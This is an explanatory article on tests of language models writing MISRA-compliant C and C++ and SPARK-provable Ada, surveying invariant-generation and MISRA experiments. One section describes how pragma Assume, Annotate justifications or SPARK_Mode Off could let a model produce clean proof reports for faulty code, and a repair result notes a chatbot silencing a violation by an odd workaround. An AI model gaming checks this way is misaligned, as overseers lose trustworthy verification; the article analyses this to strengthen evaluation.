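# Experiments with language models writing MISRA-compliant C and SPARK-provable code

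## What MISRA C and SPARK tools check

MISRA C is a set of guidelines that restrict the C programming language to constructs that are harder to misuse and easier to analyse. SPARK is a subset of the Ada language with added annotations that let a tool prove properties of a program before it runs. Engineers use both in software whose failure can injure people, such as the control code of cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices. The usual tool for MISRA C is a static analyser, which inspects source code without running it and reports violations of the guidelines. The tool for SPARK is GNATprove, which tries to prove that the code cannot fail in certain ways and that it does what its annotations state. Since 2023, researchers and tool makers have tested whether large language models can write code that passes these tools' checks. A MISRA analyser and GNATprove check quite different things,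 so passing one does not mean the same as passing the other.

### Why critical projects restrict C

C has compilers for almost every processor and produces fast code with no hidden overhead, which made it the most widely used language for embedded systems. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, trace its dangers to these same strengths. The C standard leaves some behaviour undefined, meaning that it places no requirement on what the compiled program does. For example, if a program shifts a 32-bit variable holding 1 left by 32 places, most Intel-compatible processors leave it at 1 instead of the expected 0, because they use only the lowest five bits of the shift count and so shift by 0. The standard allows either result, or any other. C also performs no checks at run time, so a write past the end of an array can silently corrupt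 whatever is stored next to it.

Safety standards for cars, railways and aircraft mandate or recommend a restricted subset of C. MISRA, whose name once stood for Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, published its first guidelines for C in 1998, after Ford and Land Rover had each begun writing in-house rules for vehicle software. Later editions address every industry that writes critical C. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* documents the 2025 edition for users of its analyser.

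### What MISRA C asks for

A MISRA guideline is either a rule or a directive. A rule concerns only the source code, so a tool can in principle check it. MathWorks' *MISRA C* cites Rule 11.1 in the 2023 edition, which forbids conversions between a pointer to a function and any other type. A directive also depends on documents, the development process or judgement. Directive 1.1 requires the project to document and understand any compiler-dependent behaviour that affects the program's output, and no analyser can establish from the source files that the project has done so.

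Each guideline is also classed as mandatory, required or advisory. A project may never violate a mandatory guideline, and may violate a required one only under a deviation, which is a documented and justified exception. Advisory guidelines are recommendations, so the project must identify violations of them but needs no deviation. Under the rules for compliance claims in MISRA (2020), the customer and supplier may tighten these categories at the start of a project, or set an advisory guideline aside with a written reason, but they may not relax a required one.

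A deviation record names the guideline, describes the circumstances in which a violation is acceptable, gives the reason and lists the precautions. The reason can be access to hardware or the use of older code from outside the project, provided that a designated technical authority consents, but never the developer's convenience. This procedure is based on the view that a violation is not necessarily a bug. Bagnara and colleagues, who work for the analyser vendor BUGSENG, give the example of converting an integer to a pointer, which Rule 11.4 discourages. An embedded program may need this conversion to access a hardware register at a fixed address. The programmer then has to show that the conversion is necessary and safe, and a colleague should be able to see both quickly.

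Analysers can miss violations and raise false alarms, and better engineering will not eliminate either problem. Some rules are decidable, which means that a correct and properly configured tool can always tell whether code complies. Others depend on what happens when the program runs, such as the value a variable holds, and no tool can check these in every case. MISRA's example is a function that declares a variable without giving it a value, passes its address to a second function in another file, and then returns the variable's value. Whether the variable has been given a value by then depends on the second function, which the analyser may not see. Bagnara and colleagues count 40 guidelines that depend on the program's meaning in this way, out of 173 in the 2012 edition as amended in 2016. When a tool cannot tell whether code breaks a rule, it can report nothing and risk missing a violation,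 or report a violation and risk a false alarm. Two analysers can therefore give different counts for the same file, and an empty report does not prove that the file has no violations.

Even a perfect MISRA analyser could not show that code does what it is meant to do. A function that should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller can satisfy every MISRA rule, because the rules don't specify what the function should do. MISRA disclaims any promise that following its guidelines makes software free of errors, and it expects a project to establish correct requirements, a consistent design and adequate tests by other means. Besides an analyser's output, a claim of compliance must cover a disciplined development process, an exact list of the guidelines in force, evidence that the enforcement works, the extent of the deviations, and the status of code from outside the project. Strictly,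 then, compliance applies to a project, not to a file fresh from a language model. An experiment that counts violations in such files measures something narrower than compliance, though still useful.

### What SPARK adds to Ada

Ada is stricter than C. Its compiler enforces strong typing, and the running program checks array indexes and arithmetic and raises an exception, an error signal that interrupts normal execution, when a check fails. SPARK's GNATprove tool tries to show, before the program runs, that no such check can fail. To make this proof practical, SPARK excludes or restricts some Ada features. Ordinary functions may not have side effects, and pointers must follow an ownership policy that prevents two of them from giving access to the same changeable data. According to *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a chapter of the user's guide from AdaCore, which develops the tools, proof would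 be infeasible or disproportionately laborious if the language supported pointers and concurrent tasks without limits.

GNATprove analyses one subprogram (a procedure or function) at a time and uses contracts to reason about calls between them. A contract consists of a precondition, which callers must ensure, and a postcondition, which the subprogram must guarantee. At each call GNATprove has to prove the precondition, and after the call it can use only what the postcondition states, not the code inside the subprogram. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) give the example of a procedure that replaces one character of a string. GNATprove proves one assertion about the string after the call but cannot prove another, because the postcondition is too weak. A stronger postcondition fixes this, but GNATprove must then prove that the procedure's code satisfies it.

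Loops also need an annotation called a loop invariant, because the number of iterations can depend on the data, which makes it impossible to list every path through the loop in advance. The invariant is a statement that holds at a fixed point in every iteration, so the prover can use it to reason about all iterations at once.

Some properties also can't be expressed using only the program's own code. Programmers can express them with ghost code, which consists of functions, variables and types that are used for specification and proof and don't affect the running program. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations* gives an example in which a ghost sequence represents the contents of a linked list. The append operation's contract can use that sequence to state that the length grows by one, the new element comes last and the earlier elements keep their places.

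GNATprove works in three stages: check, flow and proof (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025, *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*). The check stage confirms that the code belongs to the SPARK subset. Flow analysis follows data through the program and reports problems such as reads of variables that have no value yet. The proof stage turns what remains into proof obligations, each a single logical statement such as "this index is within bounds", and passes them to automatic solvers.

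The user chooses a proof level, which sets the solvers GNATprove uses and how long each can spend on an attempt. AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove* defines five levels. Level 0 gives cvc5 one second per attempt. Level 1 adds Z3 and Alt-Ergo with the same limit, and levels 2, 3 and 4 raise the limit to 5, 20 and 60 seconds. Because these limits are in seconds, a slow or busy machine can leave a check unproved that a faster one proves, which may explain some differences in success rates between experiments. When results must be repeatable, AdaCore advises limiting reasoning steps instead.

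GNATprove may fail to prove a check because the property is false, because it is true but needs an annotation that nobody has written, or because it is too hard for the solvers. Solvers often struggle with division, remainders and floating-point arithmetic. GNATprove reports all of these cases in the same way, usually as a message of "medium" severity, and some papers call these messages "mediums".

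A clean result can also mislead. By default, GNATprove exits with status zero, the conventional signal of success, even when checks remain unproved. An agent (a language model that runs tools and edits files over many steps) could mistake that for a finished proof. Contradictions are a harder problem. No call can satisfy a precondition that requires X to be both above 5 and below 5, and a solver can derive anything from such a precondition. GNATprove searches for these contradictions only if the user asks, and even then it finds only some.

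### From Stone to Platinum

AdaCore sorts the possible results into five levels of assurance, each building on the one before. These are separate from the proof levels 0 to 4.

| Level | What the analysis establishes | Where AdaCore advises it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK | Only as a step during adoption |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data, and correct data flow | As much of the code as possible |
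| Silver | No run-time errors such as overflow or out-of-bounds access | The default target for critical software |
| Gold | Selected functional properties, such as a safety rule that must always hold | Parts with specific safety or security properties |
| Platinum | The full functional specification | Only the most critical parts, because of the cost |

Silver's one standing exception is memory exhaustion, which SPARK analysis does not cover. Silver also does not establish that the program computes the right result, so a routine that triples a number when it should double it can reach Silver. Gold can rule out this mistake, but only if someone has written a contract that specifies doubling. The commands for Silver and Gold run the same analysis, and only the contracts differ. AdaCore's *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (2026) uses Gold to mean functional correctness in general,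 which is a broader claim than the user's guide makes for it. A report that a model has produced Gold code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which properties the contracts state.

### A loop that doubles a number

Cramer and McIntyre explain loop invariants with a small procedure that doubles X by adding 2 to a total X times. The version here uses different names and adds a contract.

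```ada
procedure Double (X : in Natural; Twice : out Natural)
  with Pre  => X <= Natural'Last / 2,
       Post => Twice = 2 * X
is
   Steps : Natural := 0;
begin
   Twice := 0;
   while Steps < X loop
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Twice = 2 * Steps);
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Steps < X);
      Twice := Twice + 2;
      Steps := Steps + 1;
   end loop;
end Double;
```

Natural is Ada's type for whole numbers from zero upwards. With 32-bit integers its largest value, Natural'Last, is 2,147,483,647.

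GNATprove checks each invariant twice, once for the first iteration and once for an arbitrary later one. In the first iteration, Twice and Steps are both 0, so Twice equals 2 × Steps, and Steps is below X because the loop test has just succeeded. For a later iteration, GNATprove assumes that the invariants held in the previous one. The body has since added 2 to Twice and 1 to Steps, so Twice and 2 × Steps have both grown by 2 and are still equal. Steps is still below X because the loop test has succeeded again.

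Without the precondition, the line that begins with "Pre", GNATprove cannot prove that adding 2 never takes Twice past Natural'Last. The invariants establish that Twice is 2 × Steps and that Steps is at most X − 1, so the sum is at most 2 × X, but nothing keeps 2 × X within the type's range. If a caller passes 1,073,741,824, the last iteration begins with Twice at 2,147,483,646, and adding 2 gives 2,147,483,648, one more than the type can hold. GNATprove reports that the overflow check might fail. The error is real, and no change to the invariants could remove it.

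The precondition prevents overflow by limiting X to Natural'Last / 2, which is 1,073,741,823 because integer division drops the remainder. Then 2 × X is at most 2,147,483,646, so the additions and the postcondition's multiplication all stay in range. With this repair, every caller must now prove that its argument is small enough.

The prover can still use the limit on X inside the loop because the loop never changes X. In the language reference, AdaCore's *Statements* treats an invariant as a cut point, where a prover may discard what it had established about variables the loop modifies. The second invariant, which looks redundant next to the loop test, keeps the fact that Steps is below X available after the cut point.

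SPARK requires a loop invariant to hold only when execution reaches it inside the loop, as AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas* notes, whereas textbooks usually require it to hold when the loop ends. The second invariant in this procedure is false when the loop ends, so the proof of the postcondition relies on the last iteration. Steps is below X at the start of that iteration, and the body adds 1, so Steps is then at most X. The loop then stops, so Steps is not below X and must equal X. Twice is still 2 × Steps after the body, so it equals 2 × X, as the postcondition requires. If X is 0, the loop never starts, and both sides of the postcondition are 0.

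Choosing the invariant is the hard part. If the invariant were "Twice is at most 2 × Steps" instead of the equality, both invariant checks and the overflow check would still succeed, but the postcondition check would fail because the prover could prove only that the result is at most 2 × X. GNATprove would report the failure at the postcondition, although the invariant needs to change. A proved postcondition holds only if the procedure returns. To prove that it does, the programmer can add a loop variant, which is a value that must progress at every iteration. Steps would work here because it increases each time.

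### Three ways to take a check out of the proof

SPARK has three constructs that let a programmer proceed without a proof. All three have proper uses, but they can also produce a clean report for a faulty program, which matters when a language model is rewarded for clean reports.

Pragma Assume states a property that GNATprove uses without checking it. It is meant for facts about the world outside the program. GCC's *Pragma Assume* gives the size of a machine integer as an example, and AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* describes a clock counter that cannot overflow because the device never runs for long enough. GNATprove can use one assumption to prove many checks, so AdaCore recommends keeping assumptions small and inspecting them carefully. In the doubling procedure, a programmer could delete the precondition and assume just before the addition that Twice is at most Natural'Last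 − 2. GNATprove would no longer flag the addition, but the program would still overflow for X = 1,073,741,824.

Programmers can use pragma Annotate to justify an individual check message. They mark the message as False_Positive if the check cannot fail but GNATprove could not prove it, or as Intentional if the check can fail but this is not a bug, and add a reason for reviewers. GNATprove treats both labels alike and does not test the reason. A pragma placed after a whole loop or if-statement covers matching messages anywhere inside that statement.

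SPARK_Mode marks which code GNATprove analyses. Setting it to Off excludes code from the analysis, which is appropriate for code that cannot be SPARK. In AdaCore's migration of the C program curl, for example, the thin wrappers that connect the new Ada code to the remaining C have SPARK_Mode set to Off. Callers can still rely on an excluded subprogram's contract, so someone has to verify that contract by testing or review. If the body of the doubling procedure were excluded, GNATprove would prove nothing about the loop but would still assume at every call that the result is 2 × X.

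*Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, part of NVIDIA's published process for SPARK, calls for a review of every justification that relies on Annotate or Assume.

### Four tasks for a language model

Researchers and tool makers have given language models four tasks with these tools. One is writing code from a description, most often C that should follow MISRA rules. An analyser can count the rule violations in the code, but checking whether it fits the description requires testing or reading it.

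In a repair task, the model receives existing code with the analyser's messages and must remove the cause of each message without changing what the program does. The analyser confirms that the messages are gone, but not that the program still behaves the same way. MISRA warns that late rework of this kind easily introduces new defects.

In the annotation task, a model receives working SPARK code and adds the annotations missing from the proof, typically loop invariants and assertions. Cramer and McIntyre built their tool Marmaragan for this task and instructed the model not to change the program's functionality. GNATprove is a reliable check here because the code and its contracts are fixed, so a wrong invariant fails unless the model uses an assumption or a justification.

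The most ambitious task is to write code and proof together, from an informal description or by translating C. If the model also writes the contracts, GNATprove checks the code against the model's own specification. For example, if the model gave the doubling procedure only the postcondition that Twice is at least X, GNATprove would prove it completely, but a procedure that tripled its input could satisfy the same contract.

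## 2023 to early 2025: chat models add missing loop invariants

The first proof experiments gave a chat model a finished program and asked it only for the missing annotations, mainly loop invariants. Researchers tried this on C programs in 2023, and a tool called Marmaragan did the same for SPARK in 2024.

### ChatGPT and C loops

*Can ChatGPT Support CPAchecker with Useful Loop Invariants?* (Richter, 2023) presented the idea as work in progress at a workshop in September. *Can ChatGPT support software verification?* (Jansen, Richter and Wehrheim, 2023) then reported an experiment on 106 C programs from an annual competition for verification tools. Each program had one loop, assertions known to hold, and a human-written invariant. The researchers deleted the invariant and asked the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for up to five replacements per program.

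They distinguished valid invariants from useful ones. A valid invariant holds before the loop starts and after every iteration. A useful one also lets a verifier prove an assertion that it could not prove otherwise. In one program, x starts at n and y at 0, each iteration subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y until x is 0, and an assertion after the loop states that y equals n. The model's answer, that x + y equals n, is both valid and useful. That x is at most n is also valid, but it does not help prove the assertion.

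Frama-C, a verification tool for C, confirmed at least one valid invariant for 75 of the 106 programs. Of those 75, it could prove 22 with the model's invariants and 28 with the human ones. Jansen and colleagues also tried CPAchecker, an automatic verifier, after restricting its own search for invariants. The model's invariants let it verify 15 programs that it could not verify without them, and the human ones did so for 19. With both tools, the model's invariants worked for nearly four fifths as many programs as the human ones, although the 22 programs proved with Frama-C were only about a fifth of the 106.

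Part of this success came from copying, which needed little reasoning and which a short script could probably have done. For 30 programs, the model proposed a condition that already appeared in a nearby assertion, and 23 of these copies were valid. Copying produced 11 of the 22 useful invariants for Frama-C and 5 of the 15 for CPAchecker.

Jansen and colleagues fixed one failure by passing Frama-C's error message back to the model, which they did not do in their main experiment. For a loop that doubles y at every step, the model had proposed that y equals 2 to the power x. This is true, but Frama-C rejected it because the power function returns a floating-point number. After receiving the error message, the model expressed the power as a bit shift, and Frama-C accepted it. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, 2024) made the exchange between model and checking tool a central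 part of its method. Its prompts also gave general hints, such as to look for bounds on the loop variables or to state which part of an array has not changed.

### How Marmaragan works

Marmaragan brought the task to SPARK, with built-in feedback. McIntyre released the open-source code, written for a diploma thesis at TU Dresden, as *marmaragan* (2024). McIntyre and Cramer, who works for the German security company secunet, published their results in February 2025. Emmanuel Debanne had developed a closed-source predecessor, Sparkilo, from Cramer's ideas. Sparkilo already offered retries and a prompt asking the model to reason before answering, and Marmaragan includes two of Debanne's functions. Cramer and McIntyre give no results for Sparkilo.

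Marmaragan starts from a SPARK project whose contracts and code are complete but whose proof is not. Its prompt contains the specification files, the file with the executable code, and the checks that GNATprove could not prove. Each unproved check comes with the line of code concerned, the line below it and GNATprove's message, which can include a counterexample. In one case, the message is that a search function might return "not found" even though the value is present, when it is required to report success.

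The only changes the prompt allows are new pragma statements, such as loop invariants and assertions, and new for-loops and if-statements that contain only pragmas. These loops and if-statements can lead the solvers through a proof step by step or case by case without altering what the program computes. The model returns the whole file, and GNATprove checks it. A task counts as solved only if no errors or unproved checks remain. Cramer and McIntyre give no partial credit, because the number of remaining messages is a poor guide to how close a proof is to completion.

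Two settings limit how many answers the model can give for each task. The first, n, is the number of answers to each prompt. These answers usually differ because the model samples its output at random. The second, r, is the number of retries. In each retry, the model receives a failed attempt and the checks it left unproved, then gives n new answers. The model therefore gives at most n(r + 1) answers per task. Cramer and McIntyre fixed this maximum at 12 and compared five combinations, from n = 12 with no retries to n = 2 with 5 retries, to find out whether fresh attempts or corrections work better within the same limit.

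They first tried GPT-4. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, they used it for the main experiment because it solved more tasks in small tests and cost much less.

### Seventy-one tasks from sixteen programs

Cramer and McIntyre took programs that GNATprove could already prove and deleted some of the annotations. They report 16 programs, although their breakdown by source adds up to 18. Five come from Argu, a verified tool that Cramer wrote. Two come from a SPARK tutorial, and 11 from a public collection of common algorithms in SPARK, such as copying an array or finding a value in it.

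They deleted annotations in five ways:

- one assertion;
- the last invariant of one loop;
- the last invariant of every loop in the file;
- all annotations in one loop, for loops with at least two invariants;
- all invariants, loop variants and assertions in the file.

For example, deleting the last invariant from the doubling procedure in the previous section would leave the equation between Twice and Steps, so the model would have to supply only the bound on Steps. If all annotations were missing, it would have to supply both. Any annotations that complete the proof count as a solution, even if they differ from the originals.

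After each deletion, Cramer and McIntyre ran GNATprove again and kept the task only if a check was now unproved, which left 71 tasks. These tasks overlap because several can come from the same program, and in a file with only one loop, deleting the last invariant from one loop removes the same line as deleting it from every loop. The results are therefore less informative than those from 71 unrelated tests would be.

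### Assertions are easier than invariants

The table shows how many tasks of each type the five configurations solved. The third column gives the lowest and highest counts for a single configuration, and the last column gives the number of tasks that at least one configuration solved.

| Deleted annotations | Tasks | Solved by one configuration | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assertion | 7 | 5 to 7 | 7 (100%) |
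| Last invariant of one loop | 22 | 6 to 12 | 14 (64%) |
| Last invariant of all loops | 12 | 3 to 4 | 6 (50%) |
| All annotations | 14 | 2 to 3 | 5 (36%) |
| All annotations of one loop | 16 | 0 to 3 | 4 (25%) |
| Total | 71 | 18 to 24 | 36 (51%) |

A loop invariant is harder to get right than a single assertion, which only has to be provable at one point in the program and help the solvers with what follows. GNATprove has to prove an invariant twice, as in the doubling procedure, and according to AdaCore the invariant must also be strong enough to prove the checks inside the loop and those after it. A model can easily meet some of these requirements and miss another. For example, if it adds information to prove the postcondition, the invariant may become too strong for GNATprove to prove from one iteration to the next.

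The model also did better when some of the original invariants remained. These show which quantities matter and how the programmer expressed them, and the missing invariant may resemble them. Deleting all annotations from one loop produced a lower success rate than deleting them from a whole file, probably because the one-loop tasks include only loops with two or more invariants, whereas a whole file may contain only simple loops. With 14 and 16 tasks, the difference could also be due to chance.

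### What one run achieves

Cramer and McIntyre's headline result is 36 of 71 tasks, or 50.7%. This is the union of all five configurations, so a task counts as solved if any of them solved it. Together they allowed up to 60 answers per task. Someone who used the tool with one configuration would have had less success:

| Answers per prompt (n) | Retries (r) | Solved in the first run | Solved in a repeat run |
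|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 20 (28%) | |
| 6 | 1 | 24 (34%) | 26 (37%) |
| 4 | 2 | 24 (34%) | 25 (35%) |
| 3 | 3 | 20 (28%) | |
| 2 | 5 | 18 (25%) | |

One run of up to 12 answers per task solved between a quarter and just over a third of the tasks. The gap between 26 and 36 shows how much depended on luck or the configuration. For instance, no configuration solved more than 3 of the 14 tasks that had all annotations deleted, but together the configurations solved 5.

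Cramer and McIntyre conclude that balancing fresh attempts and retries works better than relying on either alone. The two balanced configurations came first and kept their lead when Cramer and McIntyre repeated them, but no other configurations were repeated. The lead of the configuration with 6 answers and one retry also depends on a single type of task, restoring the last invariant of one loop. It solved 12 of these tasks, while the other configurations solved 6 or 7. On the remaining 49 tasks it solved 12, fewer than the 14 that the model solved with no retries. Retries may well help, but this experiment is too small to settle how many are best.

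### New programs and step-by-step reasoning

GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers during training, since the tutorial and the collection of algorithms were publicly available with their annotations. Argu helps test this because Cramer published it after the model's training cutoff, as given by OpenAI, and because its subject is unusual. Argu takes a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and computes the most cautious set that one can accept. Its proof also shows that this set is unique.

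The five Argu programs supplied 36 of the 71 tasks, and the model solved 16 of them (44%). It solved 20 of the other 35 (57%). Both figures combine all five configurations. The model had not seen the Argu programs but still produced working annotations for them, so memorization can't explain the whole result. It may explain part of the difference between the two groups, but the Argu programs may also be harder, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

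Cramer and McIntyre also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked GPT-4o to explain in ordinary language what might have caused the unproved check and how to fix it. With 6 answers and one retry, the model solved 25 tasks, the average of the 24 and 26 it had solved with the standard prompt. The standard prompt already included the instruction to work "logically and step by step", so both prompts asked for reasoning, and the result does not show that reasoning is useless for proof.

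### Real bugs and missing contracts

In everyday work, an unproved check may point to a real error, like the overflow in the doubling procedure without its precondition. A useful assistant would have to recognise this and propose a change to the contract or the code. Marmaragan's tasks did not test this ability, because every program had a complete proof before Cramer and McIntyre deleted part of it, so the code was always correct and suitable annotations always existed. The C experiment had the same limitation, because Jansen and colleagues chose only programs whose assertions hold.

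GPT-4o was also given the contracts, although writing them is a large part of the work in a new project. The success rates don't measure whether it could have written those contracts or noticed a wrong one. Cramer and McIntyre leave this to future work. They suggest that developers could write contracts for the high-level functions while a model refines those of the lower-level functions. They also call for a larger and more varied benchmark. Apart from Argu, their programs were mostly textbook algorithms, much smaller than an industrial project.

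The scoring also assumed that the model followed its instructions. The prompt forbade changes to the code, but the model returned the entire file, and Cramer and McIntyre describe no step that compared it with the original. The prompt also didn't forbid pragma Assume, so a file with a convenient assumption would have counted as a success unless somebody looked for it. There is no evidence that the model used either shortcut, and it could not weaken the contracts in the specification files because it did not return those files. A simple automatic comparison with the original would have made the result more reliable.

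The work has received little outside review. On an Ada community forum, one participant asked people who know SPARK to comment on Cramer and McIntyre and complained of two errors in the bibliography, a misspelled name and a reference that credits the Ada language to AdaCore in 1980, before the company existed. The survey of related work has a more substantial gap. It covers proofs in mathematics but omits the 2023 experiment on C, although Cramer and McIntyre presented their approach as new.

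### Later rates on similar tasks

The closest large comparison comes from Dafny, a programming language whose compiler includes a verifier. *DafnyBench* (2024) removed the proof annotations from 782 programs and asked models to restore them. With up to 10 attempts per program, GPT-4o succeeded on 59.3% and Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the test, on 67.8%. These rates are much higher than Marmaragan's, partly because 26.9% of the Dafny programs needed no annotations, and Marmaragan's benchmark excludes such programs. If GPT-4o succeeded on all of those, it solved about 44% of the rest. That is still above the 25% to 37% of Marmaragan's single runs, though the languages and programs differ too much for a close comparison. In Dafny, too, extra attempts soon brought little improvement. The best models succeeded on the first try about 54% of the time and levelled off near 65% after about five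 attempts.

Newer models have since surpassed these figures. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported an improvement from 68% to 96% in just over a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) makes clear that the 96% is again a union, this time counting every program that at least one of several models verified. The best single model reached about 89%. In *AxDafny* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5% of the programs in one attempt and 725 of the 782 (92.7%) as an agent that could repeatedly revise its answer. This gain from repeated attempts on the same set of programs is large, unlike the small and uncertain benefit of retries in Marmaragan.

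*Quokka* (2025) used 866 C tasks from a later edition of the competition that had supplied the 106 programs in 2023, and measured directly whether a model's invariant helps the solver.

None of these experiments repeated Marmaragan's 71 tasks, so exactly how far performance on them has risen is unknown. The task in SPARK has also grown. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) calls Marmaragan the closest SPARK predecessor of work at the same company in which agents write a proved security library, including the contracts. *Steelman*, a forum thread about a small model trained for Ada, reports that even the recent Claude Opus 4.6 completed the proof for only 9 of 19 SPARK challenges.

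## 2025 and 2026: models write and repair code under MISRA rules

In the MISRA experiments of 2025 and 2026, models had a freer task than in the work on loop invariants. They usually wrote new programs from a short description. Because such a description leaves many details open, two models can write quite different programs for the same request, and the number of violations depends partly on those differences.

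Much of this evidence concerns MISRA C++, a separate set of guidelines with its own rule numbers. Its 2008 edition covers C++03 and its 2023 edition covers C++17. C and C++ share integer types and operators, so findings about arithmetic and type conversions probably apply to both. Findings about namespaces or library containers apply only to C++.

### Five chatbots write checksums

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for C++ code that implements popular checksum algorithms and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. A checksum is a short value that a sender computes from a message and the receiver recomputes to detect corrupted data. The chatbots were the spring 2025 free web versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot, and each wrote one program.

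Umer checked the programs with PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyser, against the 2008 edition, because the analyser did not yet support the 2023 edition. The prompt named no edition, so the models may have written code for a different edition from the one PC-lint Plus enforced.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Different rules broken | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | 4 | No (2 errors) |
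| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | 8 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | Yes (2 warnings) |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | Yes (3 warnings) |

None of the programs complied. DeepSeek's had the fewest violations but was the only one that did not compile. Umer does not report testing whether the other four compute correct checksums.

Many of the 155 violations are small and repetitive, although all but 4 concern required rules. Rule 5-0-4, which forbids implicit conversions between signed and unsigned integers, accounts for 44 of the violations. In C++ a plain constant such as 0xFF is signed, so storing it in an unsigned byte breaks the rule even though the byte holds the intended value. Adding U to the constant makes it unsigned and removes the violation.

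One line of ChatGPT's program, which lists eight such constants as test data, produced 12 of its 18 violations. PC-lint Plus reported all eight constants under Rule 5-0-4 and four of them again under Rule 5-0-6, which forbids silent conversion to a smaller type. Those four are above 127, too large for a signed byte, so the analyser treats them as a larger type that the program then narrows. All 12 violations result from the one letter missing from each constant.

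The next most common violations were of Rule 7-1-1 (27 violations), which requires the keyword const on any variable the program never changes, and Rule 5-0-21 (15 violations), which forbids bitwise operations on signed values. Together, the five programs broke 20 of the edition's 226 rules.

Umer attributes the failures partly to models learning from open-source code that doesn't follow MISRA. This fits the results, since ordinary C++ rarely has the suffixes and const keywords that were missing. Umer also argues that MISRA compliance needs kinds of analysis that systems predicting one token, or piece of text, at a time cannot do. One program from each of five free chatbots is too little evidence for such a general limit, and later models came much closer to compliance.

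### Finding violations is harder than fixing them

Umer then tested repair in two ways. In the easier test, he gave each chatbot one violation from its own program, with the offending line and PC-lint Plus's message. All five removed the violation, although Meta AI did so by returning an otherwise unused checksum as the program's exit status.

In the harder test, each chatbot received its whole program with the number and description of one rule, and had to find and fix every violation of that rule. Umer used three rules that most of the chatbots had broken. The table shows how many violations each chatbot fixed. A dash means its program didn't violate that rule.

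| Chatbot | 5-0-4: signed value becomes unsigned | 7-1-1: const missing | 5-0-10: shifted small value not cast back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 of 8 | – | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini | 5 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Meta AI | 4 of 21 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | – | 1 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

Together the chatbots fixed 42 of 79 violations. Each worked on its own program, so the totals are not a fair ranking, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek had very similar violations of Rule 5-0-4. ChatGPT's eight were the constants in its test data, and it fixed them all. DeepSeek's five were the letters of "Hello" in its test data, and it found none of them.

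The chatbots fixed every violation they found, except that Meta AI recognised all seven missing const keywords but corrected only four. Most failures therefore came from not noticing the violation. An analyser already reports where each violation is, so passing its messages to the model would probably help. The easier test included such messages and every attempt succeeded, but it also required only one change, so the result does not show how much the messages contributed.

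The paper calls the ChatGPT model GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o mini in another, so it is unclear which model achieved the best repair result.

### A harder task in C

*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026) describes a similar experiment with MISRA C:2012. It is a technical report from an online master's programme at Middle East Technical University, dated 15 January 2026. The models wrote the code in December 2025. Öztop used ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, a Claude model, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. The report labels the Claude model "5.5 Sonnet", which must be a mistake, because no model of that name existed then.

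Each system answered two prompts three times each, always in a new session, for a total of 36 programs. PC-lint Plus again checked the programs. Öztop counted violations in the algorithm but not in the test code around it.

One prompt asked for CRC16, a checksum that a program computes by shifting bits. It specified the details of the algorithm and ruled out a precomputed table. The other asked for an encoder for Consistent Overhead Byte Stuffing (COBS), which prepares data for a serial line on which a zero byte marks the end of each packet. The data itself must then contain no zeros, so the encoder replaces each one with a count and adds another count at the start. Each count gives the distance to the next zero or to the end of the data. The prompt's test data begins with the hexadecimal bytes 45 00 00 3C, which on their own become 02 45 01 02 3C.

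COBS is harder to write safely than CRC16, which only reads the data and updates a single number. The COBS encoder can't fill in a count until it reaches the next zero, so it leaves a gap in the output and returns to it later. It also has to track positions in two buffers, and it can run out of room because the output is longer than the input.

| System | CRC16: violations per program | CRC16: passed first time | COBS: violations per program | COBS: passed |
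|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude | 2.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

The systems came close to compliance on CRC16. Gemini's three programs had one violation between them, and all three computed the right checksum. Every system except Claude did worse on COBS, and the total across each task's 18 programs rose from 23 violations to 132. None of these violations concerned a mandatory rule.

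More than half of the COBS violations, 68 of the 132, break Rule 15.5, an advisory rule that a function should have a single point of exit. The prompt asked for explicit checks that the output buffer has room, and C programmers commonly write such a check as an early return:

```c
static bool put(uint8_t out[], size_t capacity, size_t *used, uint8_t value)
{
    if (*used >= capacity)
    {
        return false;
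    }
    out[*used] = value;
    *used += 1U;
    return true;
}
```

The function has two exits, so it violates the rule. A version with one exit stores the result in a variable and returns it at the end:

```c
static bool put(uint8_t out[], size_t capacity, size_t *used, uint8_t value)
{
    bool stored = false;

    if (*used < capacity)
    {
        out[*used] = value;
        *used += 1U;
        stored = true;
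    }
    return stored;
}
```

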